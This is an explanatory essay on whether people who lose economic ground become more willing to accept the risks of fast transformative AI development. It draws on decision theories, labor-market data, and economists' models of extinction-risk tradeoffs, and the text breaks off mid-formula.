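# Does Losing Economic Ground Make People More Willing to Gamble on Transformative Technology?

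## What the question asks

People who lose a job or much of their income may start to take risks they would once have turned down. Economists and psychologists have studied this mostly through choices about money, and political scientists have asked whether something similar happens in elections. A newer version of the question is about transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI could make people much richer, but it could also go catastrophically wrong. Would people who have lost economic ground be more willing than others to take that risk, and therefore more likely to oppose an AI pause, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing the most capable systems?

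Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in Little Ferry, New Jersey, told Reuters that she had recently lost her job writing letters urging government officials to adopt particular policies, and that she suspected AI had a role (*Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). Another writer with the same loss might have a few dollars to spare, a vote, and an opinion about AI. She could buy a lottery ticket, vote for an unpredictable candidate who promises to overturn the current economic order, or support building advanced AI as fast as possible in the hope of cheaper goods, new kinds of work or a public income.

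A woman who buys a lottery ticket risks only its small price. The odds are public, and nobody else is worse off if she loses.

An election is a collective choice, so if her candidate wins, the people who voted against him have to live with the result too. Nobody can state the odds that he will make things better. Electing him is a high-variance option, meaning that the possible outcomes range widely from very good to very bad, though the next election gives everyone a chance to reverse much of the result. One ballot almost never decides an election, so she can vote for him out of anger even if she would not impose the gamble on the country were the decision hers alone.

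Support for fast AI is collective in the same way, and just as easy to express. But no later election can undo a catastrophe, and even a transition that goes fairly well would be hard to reverse once companies have reorganized around the technology. The writer may also have lost her job to the same kind of force she would be betting on. When a factory worker loses a job to imports and votes for a candidate who wants tariffs, anger and hope both favor that vote because tariffs target the cause of the loss. For the writer, anger and hope conflict, because betting on AI means putting her hopes in more of what she blames.

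### The chain of claims behind a "yes"

For economic loss to make people favor fast AI development by way of a greater willingness to gamble, five claims have to hold together.

1. The person feels the loss as a loss. What matters is the reference point, the level, such as last year's income, against which someone counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. An employee who takes a generous buyout and retires happily has lost a job and may still feel ahead.
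2. The loss raises the person's risk-taking. This is less obvious than it sounds, because standard models of choice disagree about the direction.
3. The change carries over from money to politics. Someone who starts buying lottery tickets may go on voting exactly as before.
4. The person sees the technology as a gamble with an upside for people like them. A gamble in which other people collect the winnings has little appeal, however bold the person has become.
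5. The person therefore favors speed.

Someone could accept everything up to the last claim and still want to go slowly. If the bet on AI will still be available in ten years, with better odds because researchers have had time to make the systems safer, even a keen gambler has a reason to wait. Waiting is harder for a person who is 62 or who can't pay the rent now. So the last claim depends on how long people can wait as well as how much they like risk.

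The chain could easily be false even if each of its claims is probable. If, for illustration, each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. Researchers test the claims with different methods, from laboratory bets to election returns, and later sections cover them separately. A finding that laid-off workers buy more lottery tickets would support the claim about risk-taking but would not show whether those workers want AI built faster. A poll in which struggling people favored fast AI would not confirm the chain either, since they might favor it for reasons unrelated to their losses, such as party loyalty or enjoyment of the products.

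### Taste, choice and perception

A person who dislikes uncertainty will take $500 for certain over a coin flip that pays $1,000 on heads and nothing on tails, though the two are worth the same on average. But if she owes $1,000 in rent by Friday and will lose her apartment without it, the $500 won't save her, so she flips the coin. Her risk-taking has increased, but her risk preference, the underlying taste for uncertain over certain outcomes, may not have changed. If it hasn't, she will go back to taking the $500 once the rent is paid, whereas if the crisis changed her preference, she will keep flipping coins.

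Perceived risk, by contrast, is how likely and how bad a person thinks the possible outcomes are. If she believes the coin comes up heads seven times in ten, she expects the flip to pay $700 on average, and she may take it even though she is as cautious as ever.

An observer who sees only the coin flip can't tell which of these happened, and neither can a pollster who asks only whether people want AI developed faster. Some supporters may think disaster quite possible and accept the chance, while others may think the danger is nonsense and so hardly see themselves as gambling. To separate them, a researcher has to ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, and then what chance of one they would accept for particular gains. Job loss could change the first answer without changing the second. For example, a writer who has watched software take over her work may find warnings about its power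 easier to believe.

### Losing a job, fearing the loss, and working in an exposed one

Displacement means losing a job, or a large part of one's earnings, because of automation, import competition or another structural change. The cause is often uncertain. Schalhoub counts as displaced only if AI or another such change ended her job, which she suspects but cannot confirm.

Precarity means having insecure work or income, whether or not a loss has happened yet. Fear of job loss often goes with precarity, but a tenured employee may worry about it and a gig worker may not. Fear is also far more common than loss. In the Reuters poll, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. It is an open question whether fearing a loss affects people's choices in the same way as suffering one. Fear could plausibly have the opposite effect and make people guard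 what they still have.

Exposure means how far a technology or imports could affect a job or region. It is measured from the job's tasks or the region's industries, not from what people feel. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorted 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure, by combining five existing measures. Three are theoretical, and two of those depend on whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time a task takes. The other two use records of what people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. BLS ranked the occupations on each measure, took each occupation's median rank separately for the theoretical and observed-use measures, and formed the groups with a clustering algorithm.

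"Very high" therefore means high compared with other occupations. BLS warns that the categories don't estimate how many workers AI will replace, and that they don't separate automation, where AI does the work, from augmentation, where it helps the worker. The theoretical scores also assume AI abilities from mid-2023 at the latest, so they are dated. Mixing automation and augmentation is the bigger problem for the question about gambling, because an exposed occupation can contain one person whom AI is about to make redundant and another whom it has just made twice as productive. If people in exposed jobs turned out to favor fast AI development, those whom AI had helped might be the whole explanation.

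### How many jobs AI has displaced so far

Nobody has a verified count of jobs lost to AI, and two of the available figures differ by a factor of roughly twenty. The lower one comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off employees find new work and tallies the reasons employers give when they announce cuts. Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 cuts since 2023, including 142,393 in the first 11 months of 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Announced cuts don't always end in layoffs, and the monthly figure varies widely, rising from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November. Announced cuts for all reasons were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, as Blumenfeld reported in *Challenger Report* (2026). The higher figure comes from a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist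 Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, SmarterArticles noted in *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). That would be about five million people across the whole workforce, but it is based on around 40 respondents who judged the cause for themselves, and about three times as many credited AI with a promotion. National statistics show no wave of layoffs. Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI and employment in October, as EconoTimes reported in *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

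The stronger signs of harm are in hiring. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations, especially among the young. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) traced the rise to people taking longer to find new jobs rather than losing old ones faster. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to compare occupations while allowing for shocks to particular firms. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The United States also has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would have implied, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), though the researchers who made that estimate think higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic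 hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

Researchers still disagree about how much of this AI caused. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in new graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. That need not contradict the payroll result, since new graduates take all sorts of jobs and the payroll decline is in the exposed ones. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, studied all unemployed people, who have been leaving unemployment more slowly since mid-2023. They found that workers with strong ties to the labor market in highly exposed occupations account for at most about a third of that slowdown, and less exposed workers for roughly half.

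A graduate who never gets a first job because hiring has slowed is not displaced in the strict sense, since they had no job to lose, and layoff counts will miss them. They may feel the loss just as sharply, though, if their reference point is the career that a degree used to bring. The group that AI has clearly displaced is still so small that an ordinary national poll will include only a few dozen of them, so most survey evidence on AI and economic insecurity comes from people who fear losing work to AI or whose jobs are exposed to it.

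### The possible gains and harms of advanced AI

Forecasts about AI often include both large gains and large losses. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, expects AI eventually to raise productivity by 15% in rich countries and to displace up to 9% of workers along the way, with most of the layoffs likely to come in recessions. The economic model in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* has three possible long-run outcomes. In one, productivity more than triples while employment falls by 23%, with half of that loss in the first five years. In another, AI drives unlimited growth and employment barely falls. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, told investors that the world's knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of value in 2025 and that AI could make them much more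 productive. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, reads this as an ambition to do nearly all of that work, and sees no evidence that current AI can. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Some warnings go beyond jobs. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

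Growth on this scale helps a displaced worker only if some of it reaches her, through a new job, lower prices or a public payment. Economists disagree about which of these routes to build. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services, and to put full employment ahead of cash compensation. But McClain and Park found in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) that 71% of US adults think AI will mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. A writer who shares that expectation could be willing to take large risks and still see no gain in fast AI worth betting on.

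## What theory predicts about risk-taking after a loss

Suppose a worker earned $60,000 a year until her employer automated her job, and she now has steady work that pays $40,000. A new company with an even chance of success offers to hire her. She will earn $60,000 again if it succeeds, but only $20,000 from part-time work if it fails. The offer is worth $40,000 on average, the same as her current job, so its only advantage is the chance to return to her old income.

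Economists' usual model of choice predicts that she will refuse the gamble. Prospect theory, which two psychologists built to describe how people actually choose, predicts that she will accept it, at least while the loss is fresh. The desperation threshold model, which grew out of research on foraging animals, predicts either answer, depending on what rent, food and other necessities cost her. All three make their predictions without assuming that her risk preference changes. Each uses one fixed curve for how much she values every outcome, and the loss changes only her position on it.

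### Expected utility and background risk

In expected utility theory, a person gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. She multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Utility usually rises more slowly as income grows, because people spend their first dollars on what matters most to them. A common function with this property is the natural logarithm, u(w) = ln w, where w is yearly income in thousands of dollars.

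The steady job gives the worker a utility of ln 40, or 3.689. The offer gives her ½ ln 60 + ½ ln 20, or 3.545, so she turns it down. The offer is worth the same to her as a guaranteed income of about $34,600, so she would give up more than $5,000 a year to avoid the gamble. She would accept only if the company had at least a 63% chance of success.

The loss has made her more cautious. When she earned $60,000, she would have needed only a 58% chance of success to accept a gamble between $80,000 and $40,000. Economists measure this caution with absolute risk aversion, A(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w), which is how sharply the utility curve bends relative to its slope. For log utility it equals 1/w, so losing a third of one's income raises it by half. When absolute risk aversion falls as a person gets richer, it is called decreasing absolute risk aversion.

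Expected utility theory doesn't require absolute risk aversion to fall as income rises. With the function u(w) = −e^(−aw), it is the same at every income, so a loss would leave a worker's choices about a given gamble unchanged. Paiella and Guiso (2008), in *Risk Aversion, Wealth and Background Risk*, used household survey data and found that absolute risk aversion falls as people get richer, though more slowly than log utility implies. A 1% rise in consumption went with a fall of about 0.7%. At that rate, losing a third of one's consumption would raise absolute risk aversion by about a third. They also found enormous differences in risk aversion between households, which household characteristics did little to explain.

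The worker may also doubt that the $40,000 will last. Further job loss is a background risk, one she cannot avoid or insure against, and it may change how she treats other risks. Suppose she has a one-in-four chance of losing another $15,000 a year whether or not she takes the offer. With log utility, she would now want a 67% chance of success before accepting.

Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, worked out which utility functions make people more cautious when they face a background risk. They call a risk-averse person risk vulnerable if adding any background risk that loses money or breaks even on average always makes her more averse to any other, independent risk. For such a person, a gamble she would refuse never becomes attractive just because she also faces an unrelated bad one.

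Risk vulnerability concerns only gambles unrelated to the risk a person already faces. If the worker bought shares in the company whose software might replace her next, the shares would tend to rise when her job was in danger, so they would partly insure her. Fast AI development is also related to a displaced writer's job risk, so risk vulnerability alone does not settle how insecurity should affect her view of it. The result applies more cleanly to her lottery tickets, because their payoffs are unrelated to her job.

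Hetschko and Preuss (2015) argue in *Income in Jeopardy* that job loss acts as a background risk because little of the damage can be insured. Unemployment benefits replace part of a wage for a limited time, but they do not make up for a lost company pension, the lower pay people often accept in their next job, or lost social contact and status. Hetschko and Preuss write the expected loss as the probability of losing the job, given what the worker knows so far, multiplied by the total damage. Rumors, mass layoffs and insolvency proceedings raise that probability step by step, so workers should grow more cautious before the job ends. Their caution should fade after they settle into a new job.

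They also expect well-paid workers to react more, because those workers stand to lose more. But a higher income makes any given loss easier to bear, so this prediction holds only if their losses are large enough to outweigh that advantage.

*A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population* finds evidence in a German panel that background risk makes people more risk averse. This effect appeared on both survey measures, while decreasing absolute risk aversion showed up clearly on only one. The researchers matched each interview to conditions in the month it took place. This captures general uncertainty better than the risk to a person's own job, which is what matters for displaced workers.

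### Prospect theory and the pull of the old income

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979, partly because people broke the rules of expected utility in predictable ways. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than as levels of income. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value of a gain or loss x this form:

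v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

The exponents α and β are below 1, so each further dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. The number λ measures loss aversion, or how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman estimated all three from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, and the median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ.

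If the worker's reference point is her old $60,000, keeping the steady job is a certain loss of $20,000. Measured in thousands of dollars, that loss has a value of −2.25 × 20^0.88, or about −31.4. The offer gives her an even chance of no loss or a loss of $40,000, which has a value of ½ × (−2.25 × 40^0.88), or about −28.9. The offer's value is less negative, so she accepts. She would accept even if the company's chance of success were only 46%.

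She gambles because losing a second $20,000 hurts slightly less than losing the first. The exponents are so close to 1 that the difference is small, and she only narrowly prefers the offer. Loss aversion, the best-known part of the theory, doesn't affect this result. Both options lie entirely in the loss domain (outcomes below the reference point), so λ multiplies both sides and cancels.

Prospect theory also includes probability weighting, in which people treat a stated probability as higher or lower than it is. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman used w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1−p)^δ)^(1/δ), with a median δ of 0.69. A 50% chance of loss then counts as about 45%. This raises the value of the offer to about −26.2, and the worker would take it with as little as a 36% chance of success.

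The students' choices fit this. The median student thought a 50% chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $42 for certain, although the average loss is $50. When the chance of losing was at least 50%, all 25 students chose the riskier option most of the time. When it was 10% or less, most choices were cautious, so prospect theory does not predict that people who have lost something will seek risk in general. The bets also involved no more than $400, and each student received $25 regardless of their choices.

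### How long the old income stays the reference point

If the worker comes to think of $40,000 as normal, the offer becomes an even chance of gaining or losing $20,000. Its value is about −8.7, compared with zero for staying put. Loss aversion no longer cancels out, because one outcome is now a gain and the other a loss. She would need a 69% chance of success to accept, which makes her more cautious than the worker with log utility.

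With the same numbers, and still leaving out probability weighting, she starts refusing the offer once her reference point has fallen to about $53,000, only a third of the way down to her new income. Prospect theory therefore predicts risk-taking after a loss only if people hold on to most of their old expectations.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that the reference point is what a person recently expected to happen. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 counts it as a loss, even if she earned less before. Graduates who expected a first job and can't find one would also be in the loss domain.

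In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, people judge outcomes against their recent expectations. A person who learns, five minutes before she was due to receive $100, that the money isn't coming will change her expectations at once but still feel the loss. Kőszegi and Rabin leave researchers to judge how far back "recent" goes. That judgment makes no difference after five minutes, but it can determine whether the theory predicts boldness or caution in a worker who lost her job two years ago.

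Some evidence suggests that old reference points can last. Small investors hold on to shares that have lost value, and homeowners resist selling below what they paid. Both take a risk to get back to an earlier position. But a purchase price is easy to remember and never changes, while a laid-off worker who finds another job gets a new paycheck every month, which can become her new point of comparison.

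Whether people expected the loss also matters. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, by Kőszegi and Rabin, considers someone who has an even chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If she had expected to pay nothing, she skips the insurance and gambles on escaping the loss. If she had expected to pay the $55, the premium no longer feels like a loss but paying $100 would, so she buys the insurance. A factory that closes without warning should therefore produce more gambling than one that gave a year's notice. *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) extends the model over time and treats a recent drop in expected future consumption as painful in itself. Some of the loss would then fall on the day the closure was announced, before anyone's income dropped.

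The size of the loss is a more serious difficulty. Kőszegi and Rabin set a person's utility at u(w|r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r)), where r is the reference point, m is ordinary utility from consumption and μ measures the feeling of gain or loss. If m is the logarithm, μ has the same exponent (0.88) and loss-aversion coefficient (2.25) as before, and the reference point stays at $60,000, the steady job now scores 2.67 and the offer 2.32. The worker therefore refuses the offer even when the loss is recent.

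Falling from $60,000 to $20,000 reduces log utility 2.7 times as much as falling to $40,000, and the curve in μ is too mild to make up for that. Kőszegi and Rabin themselves expected ordinary utility to dominate when the stakes are very large. The prediction that displaced workers will gamble with their incomes therefore extends a pattern found with bets of a few hundred dollars to a third or more of what a person lives on, and it is better supported for lottery tickets.

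### The desperation threshold

Poor people seem to be both more cautious and more reckless than rich people. Among 17,000 Swedes, those with less money were less likely to put their savings into risky assets such as stocks, even after accounting for how much they had saved. Yet in US states with lotteries, the average adult in the poorest 1% of zip codes spends $600 a year on tickets, four times as much as in the richest 1%. In *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026) propose a single curve that could produce both behaviors.

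Its logic is clearest in a model that the biologist Stephens published in 1981, about a small bird in winter that must eat enough by dusk to survive the night. Say it needs 10 seeds. One patch always yields 8, and another yields 4 or 12 with equal odds. The bird will die if it feeds at the reliable patch, so it should feed at the variable one, which gives it an even chance of living. If the reliable patch yields 12 and the variable one 8 or 16, the bird should choose the reliable patch. Biologists have since disputed how well the rule describes real animals, and *On the origin of risk sensitivity* proposes a gradual shift between the two choices instead of a sudden switch.

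The desperation threshold is the level of resources below which a person can't meet basic needs and has little more to lose. It exists because people often can't buy part of a necessity. A tenant who pays 90% of the rent may still face eviction. An extra dollar therefore does little for someone far below the threshold, a great deal for someone close to it, and little again for someone well above it, so utility plotted against income forms an S shape.

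Du Buisson de Courson (2026), in *The desperation threshold*, the doctoral thesis behind the model, uses this formula:

U(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) + x/50, with the x/50 added only when x is above zero

Here x is a person's resources minus the cost of basic needs, in thousands of dollars. The theory makes opposite predictions for the worker at different thresholds.

If her basic needs cost $50,000, the steady job leaves her $10,000 short and scores almost zero. The offer scores about 0.60 because it has a 50% chance of covering those needs, so she accepts. She would still accept if the company had only a 5% chance of success, which would cut her expected income to $22,000.

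If her needs cost $30,000, the steady job already covers them and scores 1.20, against 0.80 for the offer. She refuses the offer, and would need a 75% chance of success to accept it. She is more cautious than she would be under log utility because failure would now leave her unable to cover her needs.

If she needs $15,000, she is safe either way and almost indifferent to the gamble. If she needs $65,000, even success would leave her short, so gambling wouldn't help. The model predicts that desperate people will want gambles that could meet their needs, including ones that lose money on average, but not that they like risk in general.

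This prediction depends heavily on the curve's flat bottom. Du Buisson de Courson argues that the curve is flat there because below some level a person can't meet any needs at all, so further losses change nothing, and because welfare or the option of defaulting on debts can also stop the fall. Data on material deprivation in several European countries show a similar pattern. The number of things people go without barely changes with income below about half the national median, drops steeply up to about one and a half times the median, and is then flat again. But Blasco, who found this pattern, suspects that the flat stretch at the bottom reflects bad measurement, because some people who report tiny incomes live on savings or help from family.

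A worker earning $40,000 is also probably not near rock bottom, whatever her bills. Suppose food and rent cost her $30,000, and a car and health insurance bring the total to $50,000. Her steady job covers food and rent but not everything. If she gambled and succeeded, she could cover it all, but if she failed, she would lose the apartment too. In the simplest version of the model, where each need is either fully met or not met at all and the odds are even, she gambles only if the car and insurance matter more to her than food and rent. Most people would presumably keep the job.

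In *Living on the Edge*, Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues checked the model's assumptions with a survey of 300 British people and interviews with 14 people on very low incomes in France. Most of those who were just managing put safety first. Cheating, stealing and other risky acts appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship with no outside help. Many people in trouble turned to relatives or institutions for help, so income alone is a poor guide to who is desperate. If the same holds for displaced workers, most of those in countries with working safety nets will be cautious.

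The worker's former salary has no direct effect in this model. Someone who had always earned $40,000 and had the same bills would make the same choice. But a higher salary leaves people with mortgages and car loans, and it changes their idea of what they need. Du Buisson de Courson reports that as people's incomes rise, the income they think necessary rises about half as fast. A recently displaced worker may thus still have the needs of a $60,000 household while earning $40,000. Moving to a cheaper apartment could make her cautious rather than willing to gamble, even if her income stayed the same.

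### Evidence that would tell the models apart

For a gamble that would raise or lower the worker's income by $20,000, these are the lowest chances of success at which she would accept, leaving out background risk and probability weighting:

| Her situation | Log utility | Prospect theory | Threshold model, needs cost $50,000 | Threshold model, needs cost $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss, on $60,000 | 58% | 69% | 75% | 50% |
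| Just after it, on $40,000 | 63% | 46% | almost any chance | 75% |
| Still on $40,000 and used to it | 63% | 69% | almost any chance | 75% |
| On $55,000 with compensation, $60,000 still her reference point | 59% | 59% | 73% | 50% |

The exact percentages depend on the chosen curves, and a less steep S-curve would make the threshold figures less extreme, so the directions of change are more useful than the percentages themselves.

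The models predict different responses to compensation. A payment of $15,000 a year makes the worker with log utility slightly more willing to gamble, because she is richer. It makes the worker in prospect theory more cautious, because it removes most of the loss she was trying to win back. In the threshold model, the payment stops someone from gambling if it lifts her above her needs, and it makes someone who was already just above them less cautious. A payment too small to lift a desperate person over the threshold might have no effect.

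A good test would compare displaced workers who received different benefit amounts for reasons unrelated to their attitudes, such as a change in benefit rules. Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence. Schroyen and Aarbu found that people in countries with more generous welfare systems chose riskier options in hypothetical gambles, which fits both the log-utility account and the cautious half of the threshold model. But the pattern could also arise because people who take more risks with their careers vote for better insurance.

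The time since a loss can help distinguish these theories if researchers can separate it from recovery of income. Prospect theory predicts that gambling should be most common right after an unexpected loss and fade as people get used to their new position, even if they never earn more. The background-risk account predicts that caution rises before the job ends and eases once the worker feels secure again, so someone who stays in precarious work for years should stay cautious. The threshold model doesn't itself predict a change over time, but savings run out and benefits expire. A worker who was careful in the first months could therefore become desperate enough to gamble in the second year, about when prospect theory predicts she would become less willing to.

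The threshold model allows a loss to make people bolder or more cautious, depending on how far they are from meeting basic needs. A researcher who locates the threshold by seeing who gambles can therefore never prove the model wrong. Researchers have to set the threshold independently, for example from the cost of an adequate diet, a debt with a due date, or people's own reports that they can't cover essentials. Risk-taking that peaked among people with middling resources would then count against the model. The test on British and French households found the predicted V shape when it used people's own sense of security, but not when it used their measured income.

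Prospect theory is hard to test if researchers can choose the reference point after seeing who gambles. They could use last year's salary for the workers who gamble and this year's for those who don't, and the theory would fit everybody. They could prevent this by asking workers what income they had expected and only then offering them a gamble.

The two ideas can both hold at once. In 2012, Mishra and colleagues ran experiments with Canadian students, some of whom were going to fall short of a required amount. The experimenters presented the same options as either gains or losses. Students took more risks when they were falling short, and also when the options were presented as losses. Du Buisson de Courson reports that need had a considerably larger effect than framing. The experimenters invented the required amounts, though, whereas a real household has to work out for itself what it can't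 do without.

Studies of displaced workers often record who lost a job but little about how close each household came to missing the rent. If the threshold model is right, such a study could find no average change in risk-taking even though the loss had made some people far more careful and others reckless. Comparing the spread of people's choices before and after the loss, as well as the average, would help show whether this had happened.

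## What theory predicts when the gamble could end in catastrophe

A worker who takes a job at a risky new company will survive even if the company fails. Betting on transformative AI may be different, because it carries some chance of killing her and everyone else. Models of her choices about money don't determine how she should treat that chance.

Choices about money don't show how much better than death a person thinks an ordinary year of life is, which matters only when a gamble could kill them. Suppose we add 10 points to the utility a worker gets from every income. Her choice between two safe jobs stays the same, because both options gain 10 points. But if one job could kill her, she gets the 10 points there only if she survives, so the safer job looks better than before. Two workers could therefore agree about every safe job offer, lottery ticket and insurance policy and still disagree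 about whether to accept a 5% chance of dying.

Treating death as an income of zero gives implausible results with either curve. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so someone with log utility would refuse any option with the slightest chance of death, including driving to work. The desperation threshold curve has the opposite problem. It is flat at the bottom, so it implies that a person far below the threshold would lose almost nothing by dying, which few people who are behind on the rent believe.

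### How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

People do put a rough price on their own safety, for instance when they ask for extra pay to do dangerous work. From estimates of this kind, the Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), took a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption of about $40,000. He then asked how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for the growth that AI might bring. For any γ other than 1, his utility function is

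u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is yearly consumption, with the US average set to 1, and death has a utility of zero. Models of money gambles omit the constant ū, which Jones chose to match the value of a year of life. The curvature γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, the function becomes log utility plus ū. When γ is 2, it becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so an average American has a utility of 6 and nobody, however rich, can reach 7.

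That ceiling greatly shortens how long it is best to run the AI. In Jones's simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% risk of extinction each year, a figure he made up for illustration. It is best to run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With log utility, the value of life rises so slowly that this takes 40 years. By then consumption has grown 55-fold, and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, the AI runs for only four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold falls to five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so the best choice is never to start.

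Jones also considered a single risk, taken all at once, in exchange for lasting gains. AI might raise yearly growth from 2% to 10%, or it might make consumption infinite immediately. It might also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These are the highest risks of extinction he found worth accepting:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
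|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only a few percent, because people who already live fairly well have little left to gain before they reach the ceiling on utility. The ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer life, because longer life gives people more of what a catastrophe would take away. Jones found the results for log utility unappealing and noted that economists mostly work with higher curvature. The 2025 paper *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly finds that a planner with realistic risk aversion would tolerate little risk, and that only utility without a ceiling could overturn this result.

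Everyone in Jones's model has the same consumption, so nobody loses a job to AI while others get rich from it. Jones adds that people on low incomes would be more willing to gamble with their lives "in order to reach much higher living standards." That reasoning applies to a displaced worker only if the gamble could raise that worker's own living standards.

### The risk a displaced worker would accept

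The figures here are the author's own calculation, using Jones's curve with γ at 2. A person accepts a risk of death p as long as

(1 − p) × u(income if AI goes well) ≥ u(income now)

Someone with the average income of 1 scores 6 today. If she expects AI to double her income, she would score 6.5, so she will accept up to a 7.7% risk of catastrophe (1 − 6/6.5). A worker whose income has fallen to 0.7 because of displacement scores 5.57 today and would score 6.29 if her income doubled, so she will accept up to 11.4%.

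| Expected change in income if AI goes well | Income now 1 | Income now 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0% |
| Rises 10% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Rises 50% | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Doubles | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| Rises without limit | 14.3% | 20.4% |

In every row but the top one, the displaced worker accepts about 50% more risk than the person on an average income. They have the same risk preference, but she has less to lose and benefits more from extra money.

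The differences between rows are much larger. A displaced worker who expects a 10% gain accepts only a 2.3% risk, while an average earner who expects his income to double accepts 7.7%. She would have to expect a gain of about 48% to accept that much risk. If she expects no gain, she accepts no risk, and if she thinks successful AI would lower her pay further, she would reject it even if it were perfectly safe. Being poorer raises her tolerance for risk only if she expects a share of the gains. Someone who has just lost her job to automation has reason to doubt that she will get one, though only polls can show how many people in her position doubt it.

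The effect of poverty also depends on the curvature of utility. With log utility, the average earner who expects a doubling accepts a 10.4% risk of extinction and the displaced worker accepts nearly the same, 10.9%. With γ at 3, they accept 5.9% and 12.3% respectively. Higher curvature therefore makes most people more cautious about extinction and widens the gap between them and the displaced.

There are two reasons to be wary of the exact numbers. First, the calculation assumes that incomes would not grow without AI. Jones assumed 2% growth, which is why he found a limit of 7.1% for infinite consumption where the table has 14.3%. A displaced worker who expects to recover without AI would accept less risk than the table suggests, and one who expects her prospects to get worse would accept more. Second, the curve implies that losing 30% of her income cuts the value she places on a year of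 her life from about $240,000 to $109,000. That is a steep drop, and it may not match how a laid-off mother of two values her life.

### The argument from surgery

Age doesn't matter in this calculation, because a shorter remaining life reduces both what people stand to gain and what they stand to lose. It matters a lot if AI might postpone death. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about extinction, considers that possibility in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to having risky heart surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. The disease stands for ordinary mortality; about 170,000 people die every day.

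His analysis counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view) and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if p, the risk that it kills everyone, is below 97%, because (1 − p) × 1,400 would be more than 40. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

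Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk. The comparison is between launching now and never launching, and people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. If p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(r + m₀) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

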